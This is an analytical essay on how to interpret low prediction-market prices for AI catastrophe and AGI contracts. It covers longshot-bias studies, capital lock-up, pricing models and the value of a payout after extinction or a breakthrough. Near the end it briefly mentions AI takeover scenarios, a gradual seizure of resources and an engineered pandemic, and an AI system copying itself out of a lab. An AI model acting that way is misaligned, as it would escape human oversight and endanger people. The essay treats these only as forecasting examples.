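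This works less well at 3 cents because there is so little left to win. Even if yes became worthless, the seller would make only 3.1%, which is what the same money would earn in about nine months at 4% a year. Fees and spreads reduce the profit further. Say someone sells yes at a bid of 3 cents and later buys it back at an ask of 2 cents. After Kalshi's standard fee on both trades, the profit is about two-thirds of a cent on 97 cents. That beats 4% a year only if the price falls within about two months.

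A trader who exits early also needs someone else to take over the position. The new trader has a shorter wait and so a lower floor, but at 2 cents with three years to go would still earn well under 4% a year by holding on. The last trader to take over the position has to accept a low return, collect interest from the exchange, or buy so close to the deadline that the wait doesn't matter.

The upper bound doesn't weaken in the same way. A trader who would profit by buying yes and holding it can still do so, and the chance to resell only adds a reason to buy.

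Some traders sell below the simple floor. The contract on Anthropic going public at $2.50 trillion or more was priced at 0.3 cents with almost fourteen months left to run. If money could earn 4% elsewhere and the contract paid no interest, its floor would be about 4.4 cents. Whoever offered yes at 0.3 cents was tying up 99.7 cents to earn 0.3 cents. That could make sense if they were collecting holding rewards, had no better use for the money, or expected to get it back within about four weeks, as an early stock-market debut could have allowed.

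A reader can estimate how much of a small price comes from locked-up money by comparing it with the prices of contracts on nearly impossible events, on the same exchange and with the same closing date and interest terms. If those also cost 3 cents, then a price of 3 cents on an AI catastrophe is no evidence that anybody thinks it possible. If they cost 0.3 cents, locked-up money can't explain most of the 3 cents, and the rest must come from a real chance of a payout or from people willing to overpay for yes.

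## How overpriced cheap contracts have been, and who buys them

Exchanges keep records of what people paid for cheap contracts and whether those contracts won, so researchers can work out how much the buyers lost. They usually report a return, r, which is the average gain or loss per dollar for someone who holds until the contract resolves. A buyer who pays q for a contract that wins with probability p gets p back on average, so r = (p − q)/q. Rearranging gives

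p = q(1 + r).

If 3-cent contracts lose 20% on average, the probability is 3% × 0.8 = 2.4%. The 20% is the longshot discount, the percentage to take off a low price because cheap contracts have been overpriced. This discount is hard to choose because two large studies, one of Kalshi and one of Polymarket, give average returns ranging from a loss of more than 60% to a small gain.

### Losses on Kalshi

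*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) covers Kalshi from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. It includes the 46,282 yes contracts that were open for at least a day, drew at least $1,000 of trading and ended with a bid-ask spread of 20 cents or less. For each contract, it uses the last price before the close and, where possible, earlier prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days back. Counting both the yes buyer's price and the no buyer's price gives about 314,000 prices in all.

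Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% on average after fees, while buyers of those above 50 cents made a small profit. Taking 60% off the price of the 3-cent contract implies a probability of 1.2%. With the fee, a buyer who accepted an offer at 3 cents paid about 3.2 cents, which raises the implied probability to 1.3%.

It would be surprising if the same discount applied at every price below 10 cents. The researchers also fitted a straight line to the gap between how often yes contracts won and what they cost, which gives a better idea of what happens at 3 cents. In percentage points, the line is

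win rate − price = −1.736 + 0.034 × price.

At 3 cents the win rate is 1.4%, so buyers lose a little over half their money before fees. At 8 cents the win rate is 6.5%, and they lose 18%. The line can't be used below about 1.7 cents because it gives a negative win rate there.

Separate lines for different kinds of contract give noticeably different answers at 3 cents.

| Kind of contract on Kalshi | Yes prices in the sample | Win rate at 3 cents, from the fitted line |
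|---|---|---|
| One stand-alone question | 16,433 | 2.5% |
| Related questions, several of which can pay | 58,602 | 1.3% |
| Competing numerical ranges, one of which pays | 46,674 | 1.4% |
| Other competing outcomes, one of which pays | 35,277 | 1.1% |
| All | 156,986 | 1.4% |

A single question about an AI catastrophe belongs in the top row, and a series of questions with successive AGI deadlines belongs in the second. Stand-alone questions show the least overpricing, but the estimate is imprecise. The constant is −0.595 (standard error 0.611), so the true discount at 3 cents could easily be zero or more than half the price.

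Heavy trading did not remove the bias. The lines for closing prices give 3-cent contracts a win rate of 0.7% in the least-traded fifth of contracts and 1.4% in the most-traded fifth, still less than half the price. Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence that the bias is fading, because the slope of the line fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in early 2025. But this is little help to buyers of cheap yes contracts, since the constant hardly changed and the win rate at 3 cents went from 1.4% to 1.2%.

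Across contracts at all prices, takers, who accept offers, lost 31.46% on average, while makers, who post offers and wait, lost 9.64%. Takers pay more for the same contract to trade immediately, and in this period only they paid fees. But makers also lost money on cheap contracts, so takers' higher prices and fees cannot fully explain the losses on those contracts.

Both groups lost on average, even though before fees one trader's loss is another's gain, because these are averages of percentage returns. If a 5-cent yes contract has a 3% chance, its buyer loses 40% on average and the buyer of no at 95 cents gains 2%. The dollar amounts cancel, but the average of the two returns is −19%. The choice of average matters even more on Polymarket.

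### Three averages of the same Polymarket trades

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million Polymarket trades made by 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026. They looked at purchases below 10 cents in markets that had resolved by the end of that period. Buyers spent $273.6 million on these longshots, at an average price of 1.17 cents. The paper calculates returns before fees and assumes that buyers held until the market resolved.

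Polymarket groups related contracts into events. An election, for instance, is one event with a separate contract for each candidate. The researchers could therefore give equal weight to each contract, each dollar spent or each event.

| What gets equal weight | Return on longshots | 95% interval | Probability implied by 3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | 2.8% |
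| Each dollar | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | 2.4% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | 3.1% |

The sign of the average return can depend on how it is calculated. Suppose one event has a single contract, on which longshot buyers gain 20%, and another has nine contracts, on each of which they lose 10%. Averaged by contract, the return is (20 − 9 × 10)/10 = −7%. Averaged by event, it is (20 − 10)/2 = +5%. If buyers spend $10 on the first event and $190 on the second, they lose $17 of their $200, a return of −8.5%.

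Polymarket showed a similar pattern. Only 1,836 events had more than 25 contracts, but they supplied 86,161 of the contracts with longshot purchases, and those contracts returned −34% on average. Weighting every event equally reduces the influence of these large events and raises the overall return by 10.3 percentage points. Weighting events by the money spent on their longshots then lowers it by 23.4 points, because people spent most heavily on events where longshots did badly. How people divided their money among the contracts within an event had almost no effect on the return.

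All three averages are correct. The dollar average describes what longshot buyers as a group lost, and the contract average describes a contract picked at random from the exchange's list. Long lists of candidates or price ranges heavily influence both, so neither is ideal for somebody with a single question about AI. Events with only one contract are a closer match. Their longshots returned −2.3%, which would imply a probability of 2.9% for the 3-cent contract. Many of these events are probably bets on crypto prices, because most Polymarket events are about crypto and those usually have one contract. Still, single-contract events show little overpricing on either exchange.

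The contract average is also sensitive to which markets are included. When the researchers kept only markets scheduled to close at least 90 days before the end of their data, it jumped from −6.3% to +30.7%, while the dollar average moved much less, from −19.3% to −24.4%. Dropping purchases at 2 cents or less also changes the dollar average only modestly, to −23.8%, and its interval, −34.7% to −12.8%, no longer includes zero. A 3-cent contract falls in this narrower price range, where the dollar average implies a probability of 2.3%.

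### Technology and the other categories

Longshots in Tech, the Polymarket category closest to AI, returned an average of −20.7% by contract, with an interval of −35.7% to −5.6%. At that return, the 3-cent contract implies a probability of 2.4%, with a range of 1.9% to 2.8%. The average by dollar is similar, at −18.9%, but its interval includes zero. The contract average is based on 3,647 markets, well under 1% of those in which somebody bought a longshot.

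An AI contract will not always be in the Tech category. One that pays out based on a government finding might be in Politics, and one based on a company's stock-market value might be in Finance.

| Category | Return by contract | Return by dollar | Probability implied by 3 cents (by contract, by dollar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech | −20.7% | −18.9% | 2.4%, 2.4% |
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% | 2.5%, 1.6% |
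| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% | 2.9%, 0.8% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% | 2.6%, 2.6% |
| Culture | −26.5% | −18.8% | 2.2%, 2.4% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% | 2.2%, 3.7% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% | 3.1%, 3.5% |

Sports doesn't fit easily with the view that people simply overrate small chances. It has more contracts than any other category, and its longshots were not overpriced on either average, although both intervals include a loss.

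### Why the discount changes with the price

The returns so far cover everything below 10 cents, but the 3-cent contract is near the bottom of that range. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe counted only purchases below 5 cents, the return was −0.5% by contract (indistinguishable from zero), +8.0% by event, and −17.9% by dollar. They also compared prices with outcomes in narrow price bands, giving each contract equal weight. In every band from 4 to 50 cents, contracts won less often than their prices implied. Below 4 cents, where the 3-cent contract falls, the direction of the error varied from band to band.

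Contracts' average return can even have the opposite sign from the average gap between their chances of winning and their prices. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and has a 0.5% chance of winning, and another costs 8 cents and has a 9% chance. Their returns are −50% and +12.5%, which average about −19%. But the gaps are −0.5 and +1 percentage points, which average +0.25 points. Polymarket's longshots show the same pattern. Averaged by contract, their return was −6.3%, but their win rate was 0.24 points above the price.

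This is a problem for even the weakest version of the upper-bound reading, which holds that cheap contracts have probabilities below their prices on average. On Polymarket, that version holds if every one-dollar claim bought gets equal weight, since longshots then won 0.23 percentage points less often than their prices implied. It fails if every listed contract or every event gets equal weight instead. These errors are all small compared with 3%, so they do not suggest that the true probability is several times the price. They do suggest that taking 20% off every low price claims more precision than the evidence allows. A recalibration curve, which lets the correction vary with the price, is better if there is enough data to fit one.

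The right discount also depends on whether the reader starts from an ask or a bid. Weighted by contract, Polymarket buyers who accepted a seller's offer lost 31.2% on longshots, while those who posted their own bids lost 3.5%. If 3 cents is the ask, the larger loss applies and gives a probability of 2.1%. If 3 cents is a bid that a seller later accepted, the smaller loss gives 2.9%. Weighted by dollar, the losses are much closer, at 22.2% for buyers who accepted offers and 17.6% for those who posted bids.

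### Locked-up money and habitual longshot buyers

Having to lock up money discourages sellers, so longshots should be less overpriced where selling takes less cash. Polymarket offers a partial test. In an election with three candidates, a trader would normally put up $3 to create and sell yes contracts on all three. Since only one candidate can win, Polymarket lets traders in some events back all three contracts with $1.

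Losses were no smaller in events with shared collateral. Longshots in those events returned −7.8% by contract, compared with −5.9% elsewhere. By dollar, the returns were −25.8% and −9.8%, though both intervals include zero. Sharing collateral may not have caused the larger losses, because the comparison is between different events. The comparison is also a weak test of what happens over four years, because when a contract closes within a week, the seller's money is tied up so briefly that sharing collateral saves almost nothing.

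The other group often suspected of buying overpriced cheap contracts is habitual gamblers, who like small bets with large prizes and keep making them. To find them, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked accounts each month by how much of their spending over the previous six months had gone on longshots. They adjusted for how much each account traded and in which categories, then followed the top tenth.

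These accounts do have a lasting preference for longshots. They made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value, and 30.4% of them were still in the top tenth six months later, compared with the 10% expected by chance. But their purchases returned −22.0%, compared with −20.3% for everyone else, and they accounted for only 22.6% of the losses, less than their share of the spending.

Longshot purchases lost money in all five experience groups. The two least experienced groups lost 38% and 44%, and the most experienced lost about 22%. The overpricing therefore does not come from a fixed set of bad gamblers whom a reader could identify and discount.

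Bürgi and colleagues explain the losses on Kalshi with a mild error that most traders share. In their model, the average belief about an event with true probability p is p + β(0.5 − p), which is closer to 50% than p is. The best-fitting values of β are between 0.06 and 0.12. With β at 0.09, the average trader gives a 1% event a 5.4% chance.

The researchers also tried setting β to zero, so that traders disagree but are right on average. Makers should then earn their best returns on cheap contracts, but they actually lose money on them. Within this model, disagreement alone therefore can't explain the data. However, the formula is too crude to apply to the very lowest prices, because it implies that the average trader gives an impossible event a 4.5% chance.

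### Do AI enthusiasts push up the price of yes?

Enthusiast demand is the buying of yes contracts by people who are unusually confident in the event or enjoy holding the bet. The results on habitual buyers count against one version of this idea, but some demand could still come from people who are enthusiastic about a single subject. The study classified accounts by the prices they paid, regardless of subject. Someone who is excited or frightened about AI might buy one AI contract at 3 cents and another at 40 cents, buy no longshots on other subjects, and so not stand out as a longshot buyer.

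Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe note that their results are consistent with a theory of this kind, although they do not test it. In that theory, the price of a cheap contract reflects the people most willing to buy it, who differ from market to market. Crypto believers may overpay for one contract and AI believers for another, even if none of them habitually buys longshots.

If enthusiasm matters, traders should prefer yes, since people tend to get excited about things happening. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that, across 41.6 million trades, traders buy too much yes in markets that mostly resolve no. The money they lose helps cover market makers' losses to better-informed traders. Without it, market makers would need to charge more. Jonathan Becker's 2026 study of Kalshi also finds that traders favour yes over no at longshot prices.

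A preference for yes would make a 3-cent yes contract worse value than a 3-cent no contract. The Polymarket averages combine the two, so they would understate the discount on yes. As a rough check, the win rate at 3 cents on the Kalshi line for the whole period to April 2025 is 1.4% for both yes and no, which indicates no preference. On the line for 2025 alone, it is 1.2% for yes and 2.8% for no. A straight line fits only crudely at such extreme prices, but if the 2025 figures are right, most of the overpricing of cheap contracts is now on the yes side.

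Bartlett also finds that informed traders move prices more in "single-name" markets, a term that in finance usually means bets on one company or other named party. A contract on OpenAI announcing AGI seems to be one. A few people at the company would know about an announcement before the public, and anyone who traded on that knowledge would push the price up from 3 cents. This is a reason to trust a low price in the last few weeks before the deadline, but not much of one four years out, when even people at the company don't know whether there will be an announcement.

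### How much enthusiast money holds up a price

A small amount of money can support a low price. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, calculates how little is needed in a simple model where traders have equal budgets, care only about their average return, and disagree about the probability.

Anyone whose estimate is above the price q spends their whole budget on yes, and anyone below it spends their whole budget on no. Let s be the share of the money that belongs to the people above. For every dollar in the market, they buy s/q yes contracts, while the others buy (1 − s)/(1 − q) no contracts. The exchange creates contracts in pairs, so the two numbers must be equal:

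s/q = (1 − s)/(1 − q), which gives s = q.

The price equals the share of the market's money held by people who think the probability is higher than the price. At 3 cents, they hold 3% of the money. In a market with $100,000, their $3,000 buys 100,000 yes contracts, and the doubters' $97,000 buys the matching no contracts.

It makes no difference how far above 3% the believers' estimates are. They could think the chance is 4% or be certain, and the price would still be 3 cents. The average belief can therefore vary a good deal:

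- It is lowest if the doubters all say zero and the believers are barely above 3%. The average is then 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09%, or q² in general.
- It is highest if the doubters are all just below 3% and the believers are certain. The average is then 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 1 = 5.9%, or 2q − q² in general.

The upper limit is nearly twice the price. In this model, p could be well above q even if the average belief were exactly right and no trader made a mistake given their own beliefs.

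More often, the price is above the average belief. If beliefs are spread evenly between zero and 3.1%, for example, the price is 3 cents but the average belief is about 1.5%. A longshot's price is near the top of the range of opinion because doubters need much more money to take the other side of each bet. If the average belief is about right, longshots are overpriced even if people don't generally misjudge small probabilities.

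Manski's result still holds if traders learn from the price by moving their estimates towards it without crossing it. It also holds if believers and doubters have different budgets, as long as s is measured in dollars rather than people. A very small group with strong views about AI and plenty of money could then raise the price.

### The case for reading the price as an average belief

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that the traders in Manski's model behave unrealistically. At a price of 3 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 3.1% bets everything they have, and so does one who is certain the event will happen. Real people bet more when they see a bigger bargain.

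In their main model, traders have logarithmic utility, which means that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to rich and poor. A trader with wealth y and estimate x then buys

y(x − q)/(q(1 − q))

yes contracts, with a negative number meaning a purchase of no. The amount grows in proportion to the gap between the estimate and the price. Since yes and no purchases must balance, the gaps must cancel when weighted by wealth. That happens only when q is the wealth-weighted average of everybody's estimates.

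The two models give quite different prices when a small group disagrees strongly with everyone else.

| Who holds the money | Average belief | Price in Manski's model | Price with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% think 0.1%, 2% think 50% | 1.1% | 2.0 cents | 1.1 cents |
| Estimates spread evenly from 0 to 3.1% | 1.5% | 3.0 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 97% think 2%, 3% think 60% | 3.7% | 3.0 cents | 3.7 cents |

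Wolfers and Zitzewitz also try other attitudes to risk, with traders' estimates spread evenly over ten percentage points. The price is usually within one point of the average belief. More cautious traders produce prices too close to $0 or $1, and less cautious traders produce prices too close to 50 cents. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, likewise argues that both risk aversion and the spread of beliefs determine how far the price is from the average belief.

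This is a good defence of a price of 40 cents, but it is much less reassuring at 3 cents, where a one-cent error is a third of the price. The gaps in these simulations are also largest near zero and one. They grow as opinions become more dispersed, and people disagree widely about AI catastrophe.

Logarithmic utility also implies that sellers make improbably large bets. At a price of 3 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 1% would put two-thirds of their wealth into "no" contracts. Few people would do that for a week, let alone for four years without interest. If the doubters hold back, believers have more influence on the price than their share of the wealth implies. In the running example, the price is well below the 14.5-cent price floor, so doubters who can earn 4% elsewhere would not sell.

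Wolfers and Zitzewitz sketch another model, which may be closer to how small markets work, in which everyone agrees on the probability and people trade because they enjoy it. If more of them want one side, as when fans bet on the Boston Red Sox, the price stays accurate only if enough other people will take the opposite side to make money or to bet cheaply. It is hard to tell from an AI contract's price whether it has enough of those people.

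### Who is on each side of an AI contract

The exchange studies provide little evidence on why people buy AI contracts. In an earlier version of their paper, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) explain that Kalshi's data do not identify traders, even by an anonymous number. They therefore could not tell whether buyers of cheap contracts were too optimistic or simply liked risky bets. Polymarket's public records do show which account made each trade, although one person may have several accounts. Purchases of tech contracts came to $260 million, about 1% of the money spent in the Polymarket sample.

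Some of these markets are tiny. The median contract in the Kalshi study attracted $8,982 in total, counting both sides, and open interest in an AI contract is often only thousands of dollars. If open interest is $5,000 at a price of 3 cents, the yes holders have put up $150 and the no holders $4,850, so one person with a strong opinion could be the entire yes side.

Correcting such a price isn't worth a professional's time. Sellers could earn far more elsewhere over the four years. A buyer who has good reason to think the chance is 6% could expect to make only $150 by taking the whole yes side, which would not pay for many hours of research into AI risk.

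The supply of skilled traders is limited too. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of more than a million Polymarket accounts, in which 0.1% of users took 67% of the profits. That is fewer than 2,000 accounts to cover every subject on the exchange. With $150 at stake, quite possibly none of these traders has looked at the contract.

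On Polymarket, a reader can check who holds the yes contracts before relying on a price. If one account holds most of them, the price may reflect a single person's enthusiasm. If the same accounts hold yes on many AI contracts, that suggests a general belief in rapid progress, and their purchases should not count as independent opinions. A reader can also look for large accounts that regularly trade AI contracts and have bought yes when it was cheap. If they have not bought at 3 cents, that is better evidence for an upper bound than the price itself.

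## What a payout is worth after a catastrophe or an AI breakthrough

Skilled traders might decline to buy a "yes" contract at 3 cents even if they put the chance much higher than 3%, because the contract would pay its dollar only after a catastrophe had killed them or an AI breakthrough had made them so rich that they would hardly notice it.

The payout weight, k, puts a number on this. It is the value to a trader of a dollar received if the event happens, relative to a dollar received if it does not. Buying yes at price q leaves the trader 1 − q richer if the event happens and q poorer if it doesn't. Weighting each dollar by its value in that outcome, the expected gain is

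p × k × (1 − q) − (1 − p) × q.

The trader breaks even when this is zero, which happens at a price of

q = kp/(kp + 1 − p).

Solving for the probability instead gives

p = q/(q + k(1 − q)).

The trader multiplies the market's odds by 1/k. A price of 3 cents means odds of 3 to 97. If k is 0.1, the odds become 30 to 97, a probability of 23.6%.

| k | Break-even p at 3 cents | A case that would produce it |
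|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0% | The trader has lost most of their income but can still collect |
| 1 | 3.0% | The event leaves the trader's finances as they were |
| 0.5 | 5.8% | There is an even chance that banks and exchanges still work |
| 0.1 | 23.6% | The trader is ten times richer, and a dollar matters a tenth as much |
| 0.01 | 75.6% | The trader has a 1% chance of surviving to collect |
| 0 | no limit | Nobody survives |

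Informed people buy yes only when p is above the figure in the second column, whereas the upper-bound reading assumes they buy whenever p is above the price. The upper bound on p is therefore the figure in the second column, before allowing for the range created by locked-up money. It approaches 100% as k approaches zero. Traders differ in their k, and the bound depends on the highest k among those who are well informed and have money to spend.

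Most AI catastrophe contracts cover several kinds of event, so k is an average over those events. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction, which would make money worthless, and a 2.7% chance of a smaller disaster that leaves k at 1. The average k is then 0.21, and the fair price is 3 cents even though the chance of a catastrophe is 12.7%.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, derive a general version of this result. They write an asset's price as the expected value of its payoff multiplied by a discount factor, which is large when people badly want money and zero when money is useless. For two assets that pay on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on beliefs about the outcomes in which the factor is above zero. The price of yes relative to the price of a certain dollar on the closing date is one such ratio. If traders raised their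 estimate of extinction from 10% to 50%, the price would stay at 3 cents as long as smaller disasters made up 3% of the remaining probability.

### When nobody is left to collect

If the contract pays only on human extinction, k is zero for anyone who wants to spend the winnings. The buyer of yes loses the stake if humanity survives and can't collect if it doesn't. A selfish trader who puts the probability of extinction at 40% would therefore never buy yes, and would sell it even at 3 cents if tying up the money cost nothing.

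The contract can still trade at 3 cents for reasons unrelated to p. Having to lock up money deters people from selling at that price, and some people will buy a few contracts to make a point.

*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a forum post about the efficient-market hypothesis (the idea that prices reflect what people know), argues that a buyer can't count on selling before the end, when alarming news has pushed the price to 20 cents. Its example is a machine that pays $100 one day after AI has made money worthless. Whoever owns the machine on the last day gets nothing of value, so nobody who understands this will pay for it the day before, or the day before that, and so on back to the present. This holds even if nobody knows the date, because the payout is worthless whenever it comes. An early buyer can profit only by selling to someone who has not followed the argument.

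Such buyers may well exist. Strange Loop Canon, a blog that discusses how to bet on AI doom, points out that a pessimist who expects to persuade other people can profit when they agree. But the trade then depends on other people's opinions as much as on the risk. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 20%, but sees only a 10% chance that others will agree in time and pay 20 cents, expects to get back 2 cents and won't buy at 3.

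### After a disaster with survivors

A disaster that killed 10,000 people would leave most traders' finances intact, so k would be close to 1 for the running example's contract on a government finding. A much larger disaster could raise or lower k.

Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar falls as a person's consumption rises, according to

k = (consumption if the event happens / consumption if it doesn't)^(−γ),

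where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If the disaster halves a trader's consumption, k is 2 when γ is 1, and 4 when γ is 2. A 3-cent price then corresponds to a probability of 1.5% or 0.8%. The trader is buying insurance, and people willingly pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. This supports the upper-bound reading.

But survivors have to be able to collect. If a dollar would be worth three times as much but there is only a one-in-five chance that banks and exchanges still function, k is 0.6 and the ceiling is 4.9%. Inflation also reduces the payout's value, since the contract pays a fixed dollar, which buys a third as much if prices triple. Including non-payment in k counts it twice if the reader already allowed for it when checking the contract's wording.

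### After a breakthrough

A breakthrough could make everybody rich, and a dollar would then matter less to them. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines transformative AI that goes well as technology that raises world economic growth above 30% a year. If a trader's consumption grows at 30% a year instead of 2%, and γ is 2, then after one year k is 0.62 and the ceiling on a 3-cent price is 4.8%. After four years, k is 0.14 and the ceiling is 17.7%.

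The value of a payout therefore depends a good deal on when it arrives. A contract on an announcement of AGI would probably pay while its holder still needed money for ordinary expenses such as rent. The weight k could fall sooner for people who expected to become rich and borrowed against that future wealth, but it should usually be much closer to 1 for a contract on an early breakthrough than for one on extinction.

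It could even be above 1, because the gains from AI might go to other people. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models investors who pay extra for AI stocks because the stocks would pay off if AI reduced the investors' consumption. AI agents wrote all of the paper except its preface, so it is more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence. Prediction markets are too small to provide much of this insurance. A worker who wanted to replace $60,000 of income would need 60,000 contracts that pay $1 each. At 3 cents each, they would cost $1,800, and someone would have to put up $58,200 on the other side.

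Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives another reason why money might matter more. In his model, the share of AI labour that each household controls depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so people who expect this have a reason to save beforehand. A yes contract would help them only if it paid in time to count towards that wealth, which is doubtful if the exchange has to wait for an official announcement.

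*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a real wager in which the two sides would use the money differently. The philosopher William MacAskill bet $10,000 against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll that US output per person would rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, by the end of 2033. The odds imply a 20% chance. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or existential risk.

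If MacAskill valued money like the consumer above, with growth of 15% instead of 2%, k would be 0.79 and he would need to put the chance at 24% to break even. But a donation to AI safety might do far more good in a world of explosive growth. If it did three times as much good there as in a world without such growth, a chance of 7.7% would be enough. The terms adjust the stakes for inflation, but price indexes don't measure changes in how much good a donation does.

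### Interest rates as another source of evidence

Bond prices may reflect a belief that money will soon be useless, even if prediction market prices can't. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post that people who expect to be either dead or very rich have little reason to save. With less saving, borrowers would have to offer higher interest, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon. Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly wrong.

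The simplest form of the argument is the Ramsey rule,

real interest rate = impatience + annual risk of extinction + γ × expected growth.

With γ at 2, an extra percentage point of expected annual growth raises the interest rate by two points, and an extra point of annual extinction risk raises it by one. Even if every saver believed there was a 3% risk of extinction over four years, rates would be only about three-quarters of a point higher, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other things that move rates.

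Chow and colleagues offer evidence for the link between growth and interest rates from inflation-linked bonds in four countries and surveys of inflation expectations in 89. A counterargument in the forum post with the money machine is that rates and growth have both declined over recent decades, which means many of the data points may reflect just those two trends. Its author also doubts that informed investors could move rates much, because they can't profit from a payout after the event and spending more of their own money would barely change global savings. For rates to move that much, tens of millions of ordinary savers would have to change their behaviour.

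Carl, a commenter on the post, disagreed that investors can't bet on AI. He knew many who expected transformative AI soon and were buying AI stocks, partly because they gave weight to outcomes in which property rights survive. The author accepted this, having assumed only for the sake of argument that money would be worthless. If Carl is right, k is well above zero for many investors. He also thought, based on investors' statements and conversations with them, that most of the money in the bond market belongs to people who don't have short timelines.

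Later evidence has made interest rates harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The drops were concentrated around the 17 releases that coincided with Metaculus moving its forecast for general AI to an earlier date, although the simple theory predicts that yields rise on such news.

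A standard model implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or did some of each. Over 30 releases, the second figure would add up to nearly three points a year, and the researchers regard their model's assumptions as implausible. "Extreme" also covers both extinction and an end to scarcity. The earlier version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), explains that both drive the value of extra consumption to zero, so asset prices can't separate them.

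Other economists have found ways for good news about AI to lower yields:

- Caleb Maresca's newer model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), has safe interest rates falling to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets, while those who set the price of safe bonds may become poorer.
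- Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue with Hanno Lustig that faster growth improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. They estimate that an extra tenth of a point of productivity growth would raise the value of US debt by $1.3 trillion. Against this, the cost of insuring against a US default moved little around the releases.
- Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not one thing. If it brings new products that people want, for instance, extra money could keep its value even for the rich.

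According to Andrews and Farboodi, Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around releases of closed models and rise around releases of models that anyone can download. With so many possible explanations, low interest rates don't justify confidence that a 3-cent price on AGI or catastrophe is high enough to serve as an upper bound.

### Do play-money traders avoid the problem?

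Manifold users can't spend their winnings. They play for reputation, or because they like being right. When they bet on a breakthrough, the chance that it would make money less valuable probably doesn't affect them, because a correct call on AGI would still impress people even if nobody needed more money.

Extinction is different because nobody would be left to see a forecaster's score. Suppose a site penalises forecasters by the square of their error, and a forecaster believes extinction has a 20% chance. If humanity survives, reporting 20% brings a penalty of 0.04, while reporting zero brings none. Anyone who cares only about their visible record should therefore report zero, whatever they believe.

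A forecaster who values honesty for its own sake will report 20% anyway. If such forecasters hold a quarter of the play money and everyone else bets as though the chance were zero, the price will be around 5%, assuming it equals the wealth-weighted average estimate. The price would be about the same if everyone sincerely believed the chance was 5%.

Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several Manifold questions of this kind, including whether AI will wipe out all biological life before 2100. A commenter warned that traders in many of them can't benefit from a yes, which makes them "mana-weighted polls" (mana is Manifold's currency). Another user had created a market on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would resolve the relevant markets correctly. In a market on how AI would kill everyone, the leading answer was a gradual takeover of resources, with an engineered pandemic second, but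 no trader would be alive to collect on the right answer.

Some questions on the list could resolve yes while people are still around to see it. One asks whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI, will claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. Traders can earn a reputation on that question in the usual way, though its price reflects only how likely he is to make that claim.

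### A record that can only show no

Suppose an exchange sells a new contract on human extinction every year for ten years. The chance that all ten resolve no is 99% if the true risk is 0.1% a year, and 60% if it is 5% a year. But anyone alive afterwards sees ten no outcomes in either case, and a trader who sold yes every time has a perfect record.

Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence that the risk was low. Even if it is, the record of extinction contracts can never include a yes outcome, so they can only look overpriced, and any correction fitted to them would be distorted. By contrast, if a hundred unrelated ordinary longshots traded at 3 cents and each had a true chance of 12%, about twelve would pay out, and people would notice that the prices were too low.

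Stuart Armstrong makes a related criticism in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*. People who overestimate an existential risk and bet on it gradually lose their money, while those who underestimate it lose no money until the disaster happens, and perhaps not even then.

The price can drift down as a result. Suppose half the money belongs to people who put the annual risk at 5% and half to people who put it at 1%, and the price is again the wealth-weighted average, 3 cents. If they bet as the logarithmic model assumes, then after ten years in which the market resolves "no" each time, the first group has 40% of the money and the price is 2.6 cents. If the event were repeatable and the first group were right, an occasional "yes" would return money to them, but after extinction nobody would be left to use that correction.

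### Betting on near misses

To fix this, Armstrong proposes trading contracts on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or an accident in a biotechnology laboratory. These happen more than once and people survive them, so both optimists and pessimists lose money when they are wrong. For AI, a contract might pay if a system copied itself out of a laboratory and ran for a week before anyone stopped it.

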